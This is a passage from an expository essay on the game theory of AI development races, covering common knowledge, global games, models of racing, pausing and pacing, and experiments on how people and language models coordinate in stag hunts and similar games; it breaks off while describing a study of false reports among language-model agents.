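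In this example, each general gains from standing exactly where the other stands and has no separate reason to move toward the better end. Two developers trying to match each other's pace while varying it with the danger would have the same problem if their payoffs worked this way. A choice between two fixed speeds avoids this problem because small doubts no longer lead to small adjustments. Simple limits on AI development may therefore be easier to sustain than finely graded ones.

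### How public signals bring back both outcomes

Private estimates of the payoffs cannot create much common p-belief by themselves. In the global game with two investors, Morris and Shin show that for any p above one half, it is never common p-belief that the return on investing exceeds a given level, even if both estimates are very accurate and far above that level. Any range of estimates that might support such a belief has an edge. Like the developer at the cutoff, an investor whose estimate falls at that edge is only half sure that the other's estimate is also in the range.

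A public signal gives players something to coordinate on. Let a be the precision of the public signal and b the precision of each private one, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Angeletos and Werning (2004), in *Crises and Prices*, restate Morris and Shin's condition for a standard game with many players. There is only one equilibrium, whatever the public signal turns out to be, if and only if

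b ≥ a² / (2π).

When public precision a is 10, private precision b must be at least about 16 to keep the equilibrium unique. At a = 20 it must be about 64, and at a = 100 almost 1,600, because b has to quadruple each time a doubles. The requirement for Morris and Shin's two investors is lower, about 10.5 at a = 10, but follows the same pattern. Hellwig (2002), in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, shows that as both kinds of signal become more and more precise, the equilibria found under common knowledge all return if the variance of the public signal shrinks at more than half the rate of the private one, so public information doesn't have to improve as fast as private information.

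In the earlier pause example, each developer that joins takes a loss equal to 30 percent of what success would be worth to it. This version assumes that only those that join benefit and that nobody knows exactly what share has to join. All developers see the same public estimate of that share, with a precision of 10, and each also has a private one. The table shows the highest required share at which the pause succeeds in equilibrium.

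| Private precision | Typical private error | Public estimate of 70% | Public estimate of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 points | 2% or 99% | Under 1% or 93% |
| 16 | 25 points | 85% | 21% |
| 100 | 10 points | 71% | 66% |
| Without limit | None | 70% | 70% |

In the first row, a developer's private estimate is too rough to rely on alone, so the developer joins if it expects the others to join and stays out if it doesn't. The pause can therefore succeed even if nearly everyone is needed, or fail even if very few are. Both outcomes are equilibria, and a third lies between them. Good public information makes cooperation possible here, but the developers may still all race.

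With private precision at 16 there is only one equilibrium, but it is very sensitive to the public estimate of the share of developers the pause needs. If that estimate rises from 70 to 80 percent, the cutoff, which is the highest required share at which the pause still works, falls from 85 to 21 percent. Each developer becomes a little more pessimistic about the share required and much more pessimistic about how many others will join. As private estimates become more accurate, the public one matters less and the cutoff approaches 70 percent. Better private information therefore helps if the pause needs 60 percent of developers, because it removes the equilibrium in which nobody joins, but hurts if the pause needs 80 percent, because it removes the one in which nearly everyone joins.

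Morris and Shin cite indirect evidence that public signals matter for more than what they reveal about the facts. Michael Chwe found that advertising during the Super Bowl costs more per viewer than advertising to smaller audiences, and that the advertisers who pay this premium tend to sell things people want more when others have them too (perhaps computers or beer, but not batteries). People who see a Super Bowl advertisement also learn that millions of others have seen it.

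Angeletos and Werning show that public and private precision, which the formula treats as independent, may rise together. In their model, people trade an asset before choosing, and its price combines their private information. When private estimates improve, the price becomes more informative, usually by enough to bring back several equilibria. They get the same result when people see a noisy public signal of what others are doing. In an AI race, share prices and visible orders for chips could have this effect, so better private intelligence about rivals might not lead to a single outcome.

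Public information can also spread mistakes. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin model people who want their choices both to fit the facts and to be close to everyone else's. If matching others counts for half of what they want, and the public signal has precision a = 10 and the private signal b = 16, they give the public signal a weight of 56 percent, although its accuracy justifies only 38 percent. Any error in it then affects everyone's choices. Morris and Shin find that more public information can leave people worse off when their private information is good, but they assume that matching others brings no benefit to the group. For AI developers, matching on restraint is worth V to each, so an error that keeps them all restraining may do less harm than one that starts a race.

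### Whether anything is ever common knowledge

Under the traditional definition, even a public announcement doesn't create common knowledge. New common knowledge can arise only if everyone comes to know it at the same instant, and nothing in real life is perfectly simultaneous. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) point out in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that small internet delays would prevent anything said in a video meeting from becoming common knowledge. A handshake doesn't make a deal common knowledge either, because the two people's brains take slightly different times to register it.

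Gonczarowski and Moses conclude that the problem is the definition. They replace the shared instant with an event for each player, such as sending a message for one and receiving it for the other. When the sender sends the message, she knows that the receiver will know its content when he receives it. When he receives it, he knows that she knew this when she sent it, and so on without end. This definition agrees with the old one when knowledge doesn't change over time. Otherwise, it requires only that the two events both happen or both fail to happen. The content of a note sent by carrier pigeon is common knowledge in this sense even if the flight takes between seven and eight hours, as long as pigeons always arrive.

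Gonczarowski and Moses also describe two generals who want to attack at sundown and each need an hour to prepare. Around noon, the first learns whether conditions are favorable and sends an emissary, who is certain to arrive but may take either one hour or two. Neither general has an accurate clock. They don't reach traditional common knowledge before sundown, yet in one equilibrium the first prepares when he sends the emissary and the second prepares when the emissary arrives. Common knowledge in the new sense explains why this works. They note that common p-belief, with the same change to its timing, is enough if the losses from a failed attack are finite.

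The new definition does not solve the problem in the electronic mail game, as they acknowledge, because a message there can be sent and never arrive. It also does not help when each side would rather move second. In another game of Morris and Shin's, a message always arrives, either immediately or after a short delay, with equal probability, and each general suffers losses for as long as he attacks alone. Each therefore waits until he is sure the other has started. No pair of waiting times satisfies both, so neither ever attacks, even though the message is common knowledge in the new sense.

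This result also depends on the stakes. A developer at V = 20 needs only 30 percent confidence, so an even chance that its rival has already begun to restrain is enough, and both can start as soon as they have the message. At V = 10 a developer needs 60 percent confidence, so an even chance is too low. Agreeing on a starting date would remove the doubt about timing, much as sundown does for the other two generals, provided that the message is sure to arrive before that date. Each developer at V = 10 must still be at least 60 percent confident that the other will keep to the agreement.

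## How much doubt cooperation survives in models of AI races

In the one-shot arms race, one committed racer in ten could be enough to make everyone race. In a real race, developers can watch each other and change course, and the danger can grow in the meantime. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) combines catastrophe, time and observation in one model, where cooperation can survive even if nine rivals in ten would never stop.

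### A race that both sides can see

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms develop the same technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, there is some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. Once both have stopped, the risk is gone and they keep earning from what they have built. The model assumes that stopping is permanent because rebuilding teams and infrastructure is costly.

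Early in the race the danger is small, and each firm does best to continue regardless of what its rival does. As the danger grows, the firms reach a point where each would stop if the other did. Fudenberg and Koh locate this point by asking when a firm would stop even if its rival's technology were frozen at its current level. In one example, taking the model's unit of time to be a year, further development raises a firm's profits at a rate of 80 percent a year when the firms are level. The hazard rate of disaster starts at 20 percent a year and grows by about half each year. The two rates meet after about 3.5 years. A firm with no active rival would stop after about 1.9 years.

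If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and it is common knowledge that both are rational, the race ends between those two dates in every equilibrium. A firm that stops at 3.5 years knows that its rival will see this and then have no reason to continue, so either firm can end the race alone. In the assurance game, racing was always an equilibrium because neither side could end the race alone.

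The firm that stops first has to trust that its rival is rational, and if there are more than two firms, it also has to trust what the others think of each other. Among five firms, the first to stop relies on a second, which relies on a third, and so on until only one firm is left and it has no reason to continue.

### When a stop takes time to notice

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. Their example begins when both firms would already prefer to stop together. The discount rate r is 0.1 a year, and the hazard λ is 1, so disaster comes after an average of one more year of racing. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β of 0.25.

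If both firms stop now, each keeps its income for good, which is worth ten years of current profit. If both race until disaster, each gets 1.18 years' worth. If only one ever stops, it gets 0.74 years' worth. Stopping first risks losing 0.44 years' profit for a chance to gain far more. It is the better choice if the chance that the rival follows in time, discounted for the delay and the ground lost meanwhile, is at least 4.7 percent.

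News can meet that condition with an average delay of up to 15 years, although at 15 years it arrives before disaster only one time in sixteen. With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. If the average delay is longer than 15 years, stopping together is still an equilibrium, but so is racing forever.

Each firm would still rather stop second. If news that a firm has stopped takes a month on average to reach its rival, the firm that stops first gets 9.1 years' worth of profit and the one that waits for the news gets 9.6. But each firm loses about 0.6 years' worth of profit for every month that both hold out, which is more than the advantage of going second, so neither has reason to wait long. Fudenberg and Koh show that with fast enough detection, the expected time both firms lose by holding out shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

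### When a rival may never stop

Suppose each firm is either rational or a committed racer, independently of the other. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational. The firms can coordinate in two ways, and faster detection helps one method and hurts the other.

One firm can stop racing first, without knowing what its rival will do. A rational rival will stop once it learns of this, but a committed racer never will. Stopping first is worthwhile only if the firm's trust (the probability it assigns to its rival being rational), multiplied by the discounted chance that the news arrives in time, is at least 4.7 percent. Faster detection raises that chance, so the trust required falls toward 4.7 percent, or odds of 0.049, but never below it.

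Alternatively, both firms can plan to stop at the same moment. Each is then tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. If the rival is a committed racer, waiting for proof leaves the firm 0.44 better off. If the rival is rational and has stopped, waiting prolongs the danger until the firm learns this. With an average delay of four years, the firm that waits gets 4.1 instead of 10. With a delay of six months, it gets 8.1. Faster detection reduces the loss from waiting, so a firm needs more trust to stop without proof.

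The table gives the trust each kind of coordination needs. Its last column shows what happens at odds of 0.09, or 8.3 percent trust.

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Outcome at 8.3% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% | Stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% | Every equilibrium races forever |
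| 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% | Every equilibrium races forever |
| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% | Stopping first is worthwhile |
| 1 month | 52.3% | 5.2% | Stopping first is worthwhile |
| None | 100% | 4.7% | Stopping first is worthwhile |

At this level of trust, cooperation disappears when the average delay falls below about 2.3 years and returns when it falls below about seven months. In between, the firms learn of a stop quickly enough that waiting for proof is attractive, but too slowly for either to risk stopping first. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore end cooperation.

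The row for a four-year delay contains all three zones that Fudenberg and Koh describe. Below 6.9 percent trust, firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. Between 6.9 and 30.1 percent, two rational firms may stop immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 30.1 percent, racing forever becomes less likely as trust grows. At 50 percent trust, two rational firms race forever at most 19 percent of the time in any equilibrium, or at most 0.7 percent with a six-month delay.

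The guarantee is weak just above the boundary. With a six-month delay and 8.3 percent trust, two rational firms could still race forever up to 90 percent of the time under the same formula. They can do better if one is expected to lead and the other to follow, but the model does not determine which firm leads.

### Why so much doubt is tolerable

These results fit the confidence threshold from the original payoff table. If detection is instant, V is 8.8 and L is 0.44 for the firm deciding whether to stop first. T is zero because a rational rival is also waiting for the other firm to stop. The threshold p* is then 0.44/9.26, or 4.7 percent. It was 60 percent when V was 10 and T and L were both 6. When the firms plan to stop together, T is the gain from waiting for proof, and this gain grows as detection improves.

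L is small because a firm that keeps up with a committed racer will probably lose everything within about a year anyway. V is large because a joint stop ends the danger completely and leaves both firms with profits forever. For instant detection, the trust a first stopper needs is

p* = rα / ((λ + β)(r + λ − α + β)).

Lowering the hazard from 1 to 0.6 raises it to 13 percent, and raising the discount rate from 0.1 to 0.3 raises it to 11 percent. Both changes together raise it to 27 percent. (The paper assumes that r is greater than α − β, which is true at 0.3 but not at the 0.1 used in its example.)

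How much doubt cooperation can survive also depends on the assumption that no outcome is worse than disaster. A firm that falls behind a rival loses profits, but its payoff can't fall below zero. A state that falls behind might expect to be conquered. If a committed racer would inflict a further loss of 9 on a rival that had stopped, the trust needed for cooperation would rise from 4.7 to 52 percent. Drexler's figures, in which losing has a payoff of −100, are closer to this case.

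Tolerating doubt also doesn't make stopping safe. A firm that stops first with 4.7 percent trust does so because continuing to race has such poor expected results. It still expects its rival to be a committed racer more than 95 percent of the time, and in those cases the race continues without it.

Cooperation is also easier to sustain in *Racing to Ruin* because every rational firm has the same payoffs. The model therefore has no intermediate types, which were what allowed fear to spread in the one-shot arms race.

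### Danger that remains after a stop

The firms have less reason to stop if the technology they have already built stays just as dangerous afterward, because stopping then prevents only further increases in the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh show that in this case a firm compares its profit growth with the hazard's rate of increase divided by the sum of r and the hazard. In the example where the race ended within 3.5 years, that ratio never reaches 40 percent, while profits still grow at 80 percent, so the firms never want to stop.

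In this case, a higher but constant level of danger can prolong the race, because firms that expect to lose everything anyway have less to protect. *Racing to Ruin* predicts that greater danger shortens the race when stopping would remove that danger.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds that more danger can encourage racing. In its model, a lead is worth nearly the whole prize but a catastrophe harms everyone. Under some conditions, which the paper calls the "suicide region", developers deploy AI even though they expect a loss once risk is counted. The paper shows that this region widens as catastrophic risk rises, but also finds that well-designed private liability could deter unsafe deployment. It differs from *Racing to Ruin* mainly on what a developer gains by holding back. In *Racing to Ruin*, holding back can end the race, whereas in a race to be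 first it may leave both the prize and the danger to a rival.

It also matters whether a stop is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume development after stopping, the threat of resuming could keep a race going past the usual stopping point but could also lead both firms to stop earlier.

### Pacing instead of stopping

The second model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms slow down, pause and resume whenever they like. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than AI can, and the risk of disaster is zero as long as the leading technology stays within what safety research can handle. Pacing means keeping the leading technology at that limit, and several heads of AI companies have said they want this.

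The following annual rates are based on one of the paper's examples. Full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the discount rate is 30 percent. The hazard jumps to a constant level when AI gets ahead of safety. If both firms pace, their profits grow at 5 percent a year, so pacing is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05), or 4.0 years of current profit. If both race, their profits grow at 10 percent a year, but the hazard is added to the discount rate, so racing is worth 1/(0.20 + hazard).

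If the hazard is below 5 percent, racing is worth more than pacing. A firm that races gets at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does, so the firms cannot keep pacing in equilibrium. If the hazard is between 5 and 10 percent, pacing and racing are both equilibria. At 9 percent, for example, pacing is worth 4.0 to each firm and racing 3.45. But if the leader is a year ahead, at the safety limit, and its rival will always race, the leader does slightly better to race too. Slowing down would give it two safe years but lose its lead, leaving it with 3.40.

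Above 10 percent, even a leader facing such a rival gains by slowing down for a while, so racing at every moment is no longer an equilibrium. In general, the two boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. If safety research advances at 90 percent of full speed instead of 50, the boundaries fall to 1 and 2 percent. Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth by waiting for it.

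A high enough hazard does not guarantee a return to safety if the firms start too late. At a hazard of 9 percent, two firms that are level and already past the safety limit will pause only if safety can catch up within about 15 months, because both do better to keep racing if the wait is longer.

Each firm in this model can see what the other has built. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms develop AI internally and deploy it after a fixed lag. Until deployment, outsiders can't see the AI, and it produces neither profits nor risk. A firm that has agreed to pace can therefore race secretly for the whole lag. If the lag is two years, the firm can build a lead worth a year of full-speed development before its rival notices, and the rival will then start racing too late to erase that lead.

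The table shows the longest lag at which pacing can survive in the same example.

| Hazard when AI is ahead of safety | Longest deployment lag |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

Hidden models matter most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. A one-year lag breaks cooperation at 6 percent, but at 8 percent cooperation survives by a wide margin. Outside evaluators who can see internal models would shorten the lag. Even then, racing remains an equilibrium between the boundaries. With any lag at all, racing is also an equilibrium above 10 percent, although Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test of equilibrium for the version with a lag.

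### Knowing how strong the rival is

Information about a rival's strength can have a different effect from information about its behavior. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that divide their efforts between winning a race and making the technology safe. The winner deploys the technology, and a disaster that harms both states is more likely if the winner has invested less in safety.

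If capabilities are private, each state knows its own strength but must guess its rival's. A strong state expects to be ahead, so it can be careful. If capabilities are public, a state that is far ahead can also be careful, but two states with similar capabilities skimp on safety however strong they are.

Suppose the better performer always wins, losing is worth a tenth as much as winning, and full safety reduces performance by one unit. If capabilities are public, a state that leads by 0.09 units deploys safely only 10 percent of the time. With a lead of 0.9 or more, it invests fully in safety. The table averages over all possible pairs of states, using the paper's formulas.

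| Capabilities spread evenly from | Disaster risk if private | Disaster risk if public |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 65% | 63% |
| 0 to 4 | 8% | 21% |

In the second row, secrecy is dangerous mainly when both states are weak, which is rarer than the two being close in capability, when openness is dangerous. Secrecy loses this advantage if luck plays a larger part in who wins, because a state then gains less by cutting corners. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' illustration, openness becomes safer once a state with a half-unit performance lead wins less than about 95 percent of the time. They also find that states are at least as safe when they know neither side's capabilities as when they know only their own.

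Their historical cases include both effects. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that it was far behind in long-range missiles, and rushed to build more. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. In the space race, by contrast, openness increased competition, because the public launch of Sputnik led the United States to speed up a program it had given low priority. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons program secret and set off no race. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since they differed in many other ways.

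It may therefore be safer for AI developers to reveal whether they have slowed down than to reveal exactly how close they are to each other. But it is hard to reveal one without the other, because anyone checking a developer's pace is likely to learn about its capabilities.

### Doubts about types and doubts about doubts

Most of these models leave out the doubts that undermined cooperation in the electronic mail game and in global games. Emery-Xu and colleagues draw each state's capability independently from a distribution that both know. A state therefore learns nothing about its rival's capability from its own, and each knows exactly what the other believes about it before the race begins. Neither can be in the position of Rosa, the baker who knew that Karim was solvent but didn't know what he thought of her.

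Patell and Guest include doubt on only one side. They adapt games in which a state tries to show that it will fight, but in their version the state tries to show restraint. The leading state knows whether it would use a decisive lead to threaten its rival's sovereignty, but the rival does not. Both know what the rival fears most, so the leading state has no similar doubt about the rival.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* does not include uncertainty about types. Firms know each other's payoffs and are unsure only of what the other has built since its last deployment.

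*Racing to Ruin* comes closer. A firm is unsure whether its rival is rational and, after stopping, whether the rival has noticed. The second doubt is about what the rival knows, but it creates no further doubts, because a firm that has stopped for good has no decisions left. Its stop is like a single message that needs no reply. If the firm could restart when it saw no response, its rival would have to wonder whether it was about to, and the longer chain of doubt from the electronic mail game could return.

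The theory of global games would apply directly to an AI race model only if the rivals had private estimates of the same danger or prize, so that each could use its own estimate to guess the other's. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, partly fits this description. Two AI labs each have a private warning system, and each decides whether to pay for a safety project and whether to share its evidence. Because they fear losing their position, they wait for too high a level of risk before acting. A lab that shares only alarming evidence also loses credibility, because its rival suspects exaggeration. Warnings are most believable when the rival is close to being able to check them itself.

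Those results concern when labs act and whom they believe. No AI race model yet appears to have shown that slightly different private estimates leave only one possible outcome, so this part of the argument still relies on analogy.

*Racing to Ruin* at least lets us put numbers on the analogy. With a four-year detection delay, stopping and racing forever are both equilibria when trust is between 6.9 and 30.1 percent. Suppose a firm thinks a rational rival is equally likely to stop now or wait for news, as a player at the cutoff of a global game would. If the firm compares only those two plans for itself, it should stop when its trust is above about 11 percent, or about 12 percent with a two-year delay. Cooperation would then survive small doubts about the rival's plans across most of the range where both outcomes are equilibria, provided that a rival in an AI race would also see the odds as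 even.

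## Whether people and language models reason as the theory assumes

In the global game between two AI developers, it took nine steps of reasoning to show that a developer with an estimate of V = 10 has to race. In the electronic mail game, the chain of reasoning can run through dozens of messages. Morris and Shin's coin-toss shortcut gives the global game's answer in one step, but only for players who reason that way. Experiments can show whether people follow these chains, use cutoffs without following the chains, or do neither.

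### Cutoffs in a currency-attack game

In a currency-attack game, members of a group decide separately whether to sell a currency. Selling is profitable only if enough of them do it, and anyone who sells in a failed attack loses money. Attacking therefore corresponds to restraint in the AI game, because each is the best choice when others join in and a bad one when they don't.

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) compared sessions where everyone had the same information with sessions where each participant had private information. The theory predicts a single cutoff when information is private but allows several outcomes when it is common. Behavior differed only slightly between the two. Cutoffs were closer to the global-game prediction when information was private, and when it was common they moved toward the payoff-dominant equilibrium, in which the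 group attacks whenever a joint attack would benefit its members. A group's cutoff was about equally predictable in both cases, and changes in the payoffs moved behavior in the direction the theory predicts.

According to *Sunspots in Global Games*, Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007) also observed behavior close to the theory's predictions in coordination games with two choices.

In the AI example, where T and L are both 6, the payoff-dominant cutoff is V = 6 and the global-game cutoff is V = 12. Developers that settled halfway between, at 9, would both restrain at V = 10, where the theory predicts they would race. The experiments support the claim that the stakes move the cutoff, but give less support to the exact cutoff the theory predicts. They also weaken the worry that public information makes the outcome unpredictable. A group can find a cutoff by trial and error, so the experiments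 do not show that anyone worked through the chain of reasoning.

### Many levels of shared knowledge

In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) tested the chain more directly. In their game, two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only their own arrival time. Both would like to meet in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later has to go straight to the office. Each wants to make the same choice as the other.

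Someone who arrives at 8:50 has time for coffee, but the colleague may have arrived at 9:00, too late for it. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both have time, but not that the colleague knows it, because a colleague who came at 8:50 would be unsure. Every ten minutes earlier adds one level of shared knowledge, but no arrival time makes it common knowledge that both have time. The only plan that never leads to a mismatch is for both to always go to the office.

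Of the experiment's 802 participants, 680 played online for up to 10 rounds, starting with $10 each, and 122 were students at the Technical University of Denmark who played up to 30 rounds without real money. Participants also reported how sure they were of their colleague's choice. At the highest level of confidence, a player lost one cent if both went to the canteen, two cents if both went to the office, and $9.21 if their choices differed. Always choosing the office would have left each online player with $9.80.

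Online players kept an average of $2.36. Only 46 of the 340 pairs finished ten rounds with any money left. About 90 percent of participants who arrived at 8:40 went to the canteen, compared with about half of those who arrived at 8:50. Almost half of the pairs failed to match when one player arrived at 8:50. Players made much the same choices in later rounds, even after heavy losses.

These losses are weaker evidence of bad reasoning than they look. A mismatch is equally bad for the player in the office and the one in the canteen, so choosing the canteen requires being almost exactly half sure that the colleague will go there too. A player who arrives at 8:50 is exactly half sure that the colleague has time to go. Always going to the canteen when arriving before 9:00 is therefore also an equilibrium, though a far worse one. Given how others played, someone arriving at 8:40 had about a 70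 percent chance of finding the colleague in the canteen, and would have done worse if only they had switched to the office.

After the game, Bolander and colleagues asked participants to imagine agreeing with their colleague beforehand on a time at which the canteen would be safe. About three quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50. Fewer than 4 percent gave the correct answer, that no such time exists.

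Bolander and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people chose differently after a public announcement than after private messages, including work by Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker on collaboration in a market. Some participants had trouble telling one level of shared knowledge from another. In the market experiments, attempts to coordinate also did not track the payoffs. This is a problem for any theory based on a confidence threshold, because the threshold depends on the payoffs. The currency-attack results suggest the opposite, that attempts to coordinate do track the payoffs.

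### Talk and provocation in an arms race

Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested Baliga and Sjöström's arms race game in the laboratory. Each participant had one of three payoff tables, and the four treatments varied whether fear should, in theory, spread to everyone and whether the players could talk first. Talking reduced arming, even when an arms race was the only equilibrium without talking.

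Baliga and Sjöström predicted this fall in arming, but arming would also fall if participants simply kept their promises. The result alone therefore does not show that anyone used Baliga and Sjöström's code of hawks and doves.

Khan also tested whether a third party could provoke conflict by recommending aggression. Participants were more aggressive in some treatments, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Khan suggests participants may have ignored the recommendations or seen the peaceful choice as safe. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, by contrast, a provocateur makes joint restraint much less likely.

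### Why a player who stops early may cooperate

Experimenters have also run the electronic mail game itself. Dulleck mentions tests by Colin Camerer, and *An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission* examines a version with communication costs. Lederman noted that many participants in such experiments cooperate after a few messages.

Dulleck (2002), in *The E-Mail Game Revisited*, offers an explanation called rough induction, in which a player does not carry out every step of the chain. For example, players may stop distinguishing between message counts. Suppose that two AI developers at V = 10, with one message in ten going missing, notice only whether their own computer has sent no messages, one, or several. If the first developer has sent several, the second has too, unless the first's second message was lost. The first is therefore 90 percent confident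 that the second has sent several, well above the 60 percent it needs, and it restrains. A second developer that has sent several replies is certain that the first has sent several messages, so it restrains too.

A perfect reasoner would consider which of its messages went unanswered, which would lower its confidence to 47 percent. The rough reasoner skips this step, so both developers show restraint in 73 percent of abundant cases, and in 97 percent if only one message in a hundred is lost. With rough reasoners, more reliable communication increases restraint, as intuition suggests.

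Restraint is possible even if only one developer reasons roughly, provided that the other knows it. If only the first groups its counts in this way, a second that counts perfectly can still hold back once it has sent two replies, because it then knows that the first has sent several messages. Racing at every count also remains an equilibrium. Dulleck thinks that people's inductive reasoning is rough, but does not find these forms of limited reasoning especially intuitive.

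A different approach, level-k reasoning, limits the number of steps. A level-0 player follows some naive rule, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that people typically reason at level 1 or 2, even when they have plenty of time and writing materials.

Suppose the naive rule is to restrain whenever a developer knows the state is abundant. The table shows the outcome of the message game at V = 10 if both developers reason to the same level.

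| Level of reasoning | First restrains after sending | Second restrains after sending | Both restrain in the abundant state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 message | 1 reply | 90% |
| 1 | 2 messages | 1 reply | 81% |
| 2 | 2 messages | 2 replies | 73% |
| 3 | 3 messages | 2 replies | 66% |
| 10 | 6 messages | 6 replies | 31% |
| Without limit | Never | Never | 0% |

Each extra step of reasoning requires one more message to arrive before a player will cooperate. Two people who reason one or two steps ahead would usually cooperate, while two very sophisticated advisers might persuade their clients not to.

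But the starting point matters as much as the depth, because shallow reasoning helps cooperation here only if players begin by expecting cooperation. If the naive rule is to toss a coin, a level-1 developer expects restraint with probability one half. At V = 10, this is below the 60 percent threshold, so the developer races at once. At V = 20, the threshold is 30 percent, so the same developer shows restraint.

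### Language models in stag hunts

Developers increasingly use language models to advise them or act for them. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* argues that these models have different kinds of limits from people, set by their computing budget, the amount of text they can take in, and their training data. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests four models on games that can distinguish up to ten levels of reasoning, chosen because many earlier games could not detect such depth.

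Some models reason backward through long chains. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four models played 320 games based on theories of international relations. When the models knew in advance which period would be the last, the probability of war rose by 35 percentage points. In their private notes, they often explained that cooperation would fail in the last period and therefore in earlier ones. Communication lowered the probability of war by 22.5 percentage points.

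*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios about AI risks, including 317 stag hunts and 490 prisoner's dilemmas. Each model played against itself. The table shows how often the models chose what was best for both sides together.

| Model | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 18% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
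| Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 77% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 72% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 79% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 70% | 98% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 64% | 49% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55% | 44% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 39% | 66% |
| Qwen3 30B | 38% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 2% |

Game theory predicts more cooperation in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma. Nine models fit this pattern, but five cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma. Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, cooperated in almost every prisoner's dilemma but in only 70 percent of stag hunts. The two games used different stories, which may explain part of the gap, but these five models were evidently not just comparing payoffs.

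The models' choices also depended on how the game was presented. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, models made the socially best choice in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken less often, by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Without the stories, models chose the self-interested equilibrium in 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. A developer that asks a model for a formal analysis of its rivalry may therefore get more aggressive advice than one that describes the situation in words.

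In tests on six models, a trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each player raised the share of socially best choices across all the games by 31 percentage points. But in the game of chicken, messages raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6 to 26 percent, because models that expected the other side to swerve often went straight.

Knowing that the other player is a copy of oneself may remove some doubt. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that its counterpart was the same model, and asked it to maximize its own reward in a single round without communication. A score of 0 meant the models did as well as in the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 meant they reached the best joint outcome, and a negative score meant they did worse than that equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat that equilibrium in nearly all the two-player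 games. The other eleven were smaller open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Phi families. Of these, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt.

A model that expects its copy to reason the same way can be confident that they will make the same choice. This helps in a stag hunt but not in games where the players need to make different choices, and several of the smaller models scored below −0.5 in such games. Rival developers are also likely to use different models. Cobben and colleagues found that socially best choices were 6 points less common on average when different models played each other, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

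More reasoning does not always help a player predict what another will choose. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions on which players succeed by choosing the same answer without talking. They compared the answers with those of about 50 people in experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the task was explicitly to coordinate, the main models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Raising the reasoning level of GPT-oss-120B did not improve its coordination and sometimes made it worse. The model often produced a long argument and then chose the first option on the list.

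### When reports are false

Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, studied groups of language models in which some public reports were wrong. They tested DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 5.0, GLM-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, and each group consisted of copies of one model. The agents chose in turn between stag and hare, and each could see the choices reported before its own. A program reversed some agents' choices, reported the reversed choices to the others and carried them out.

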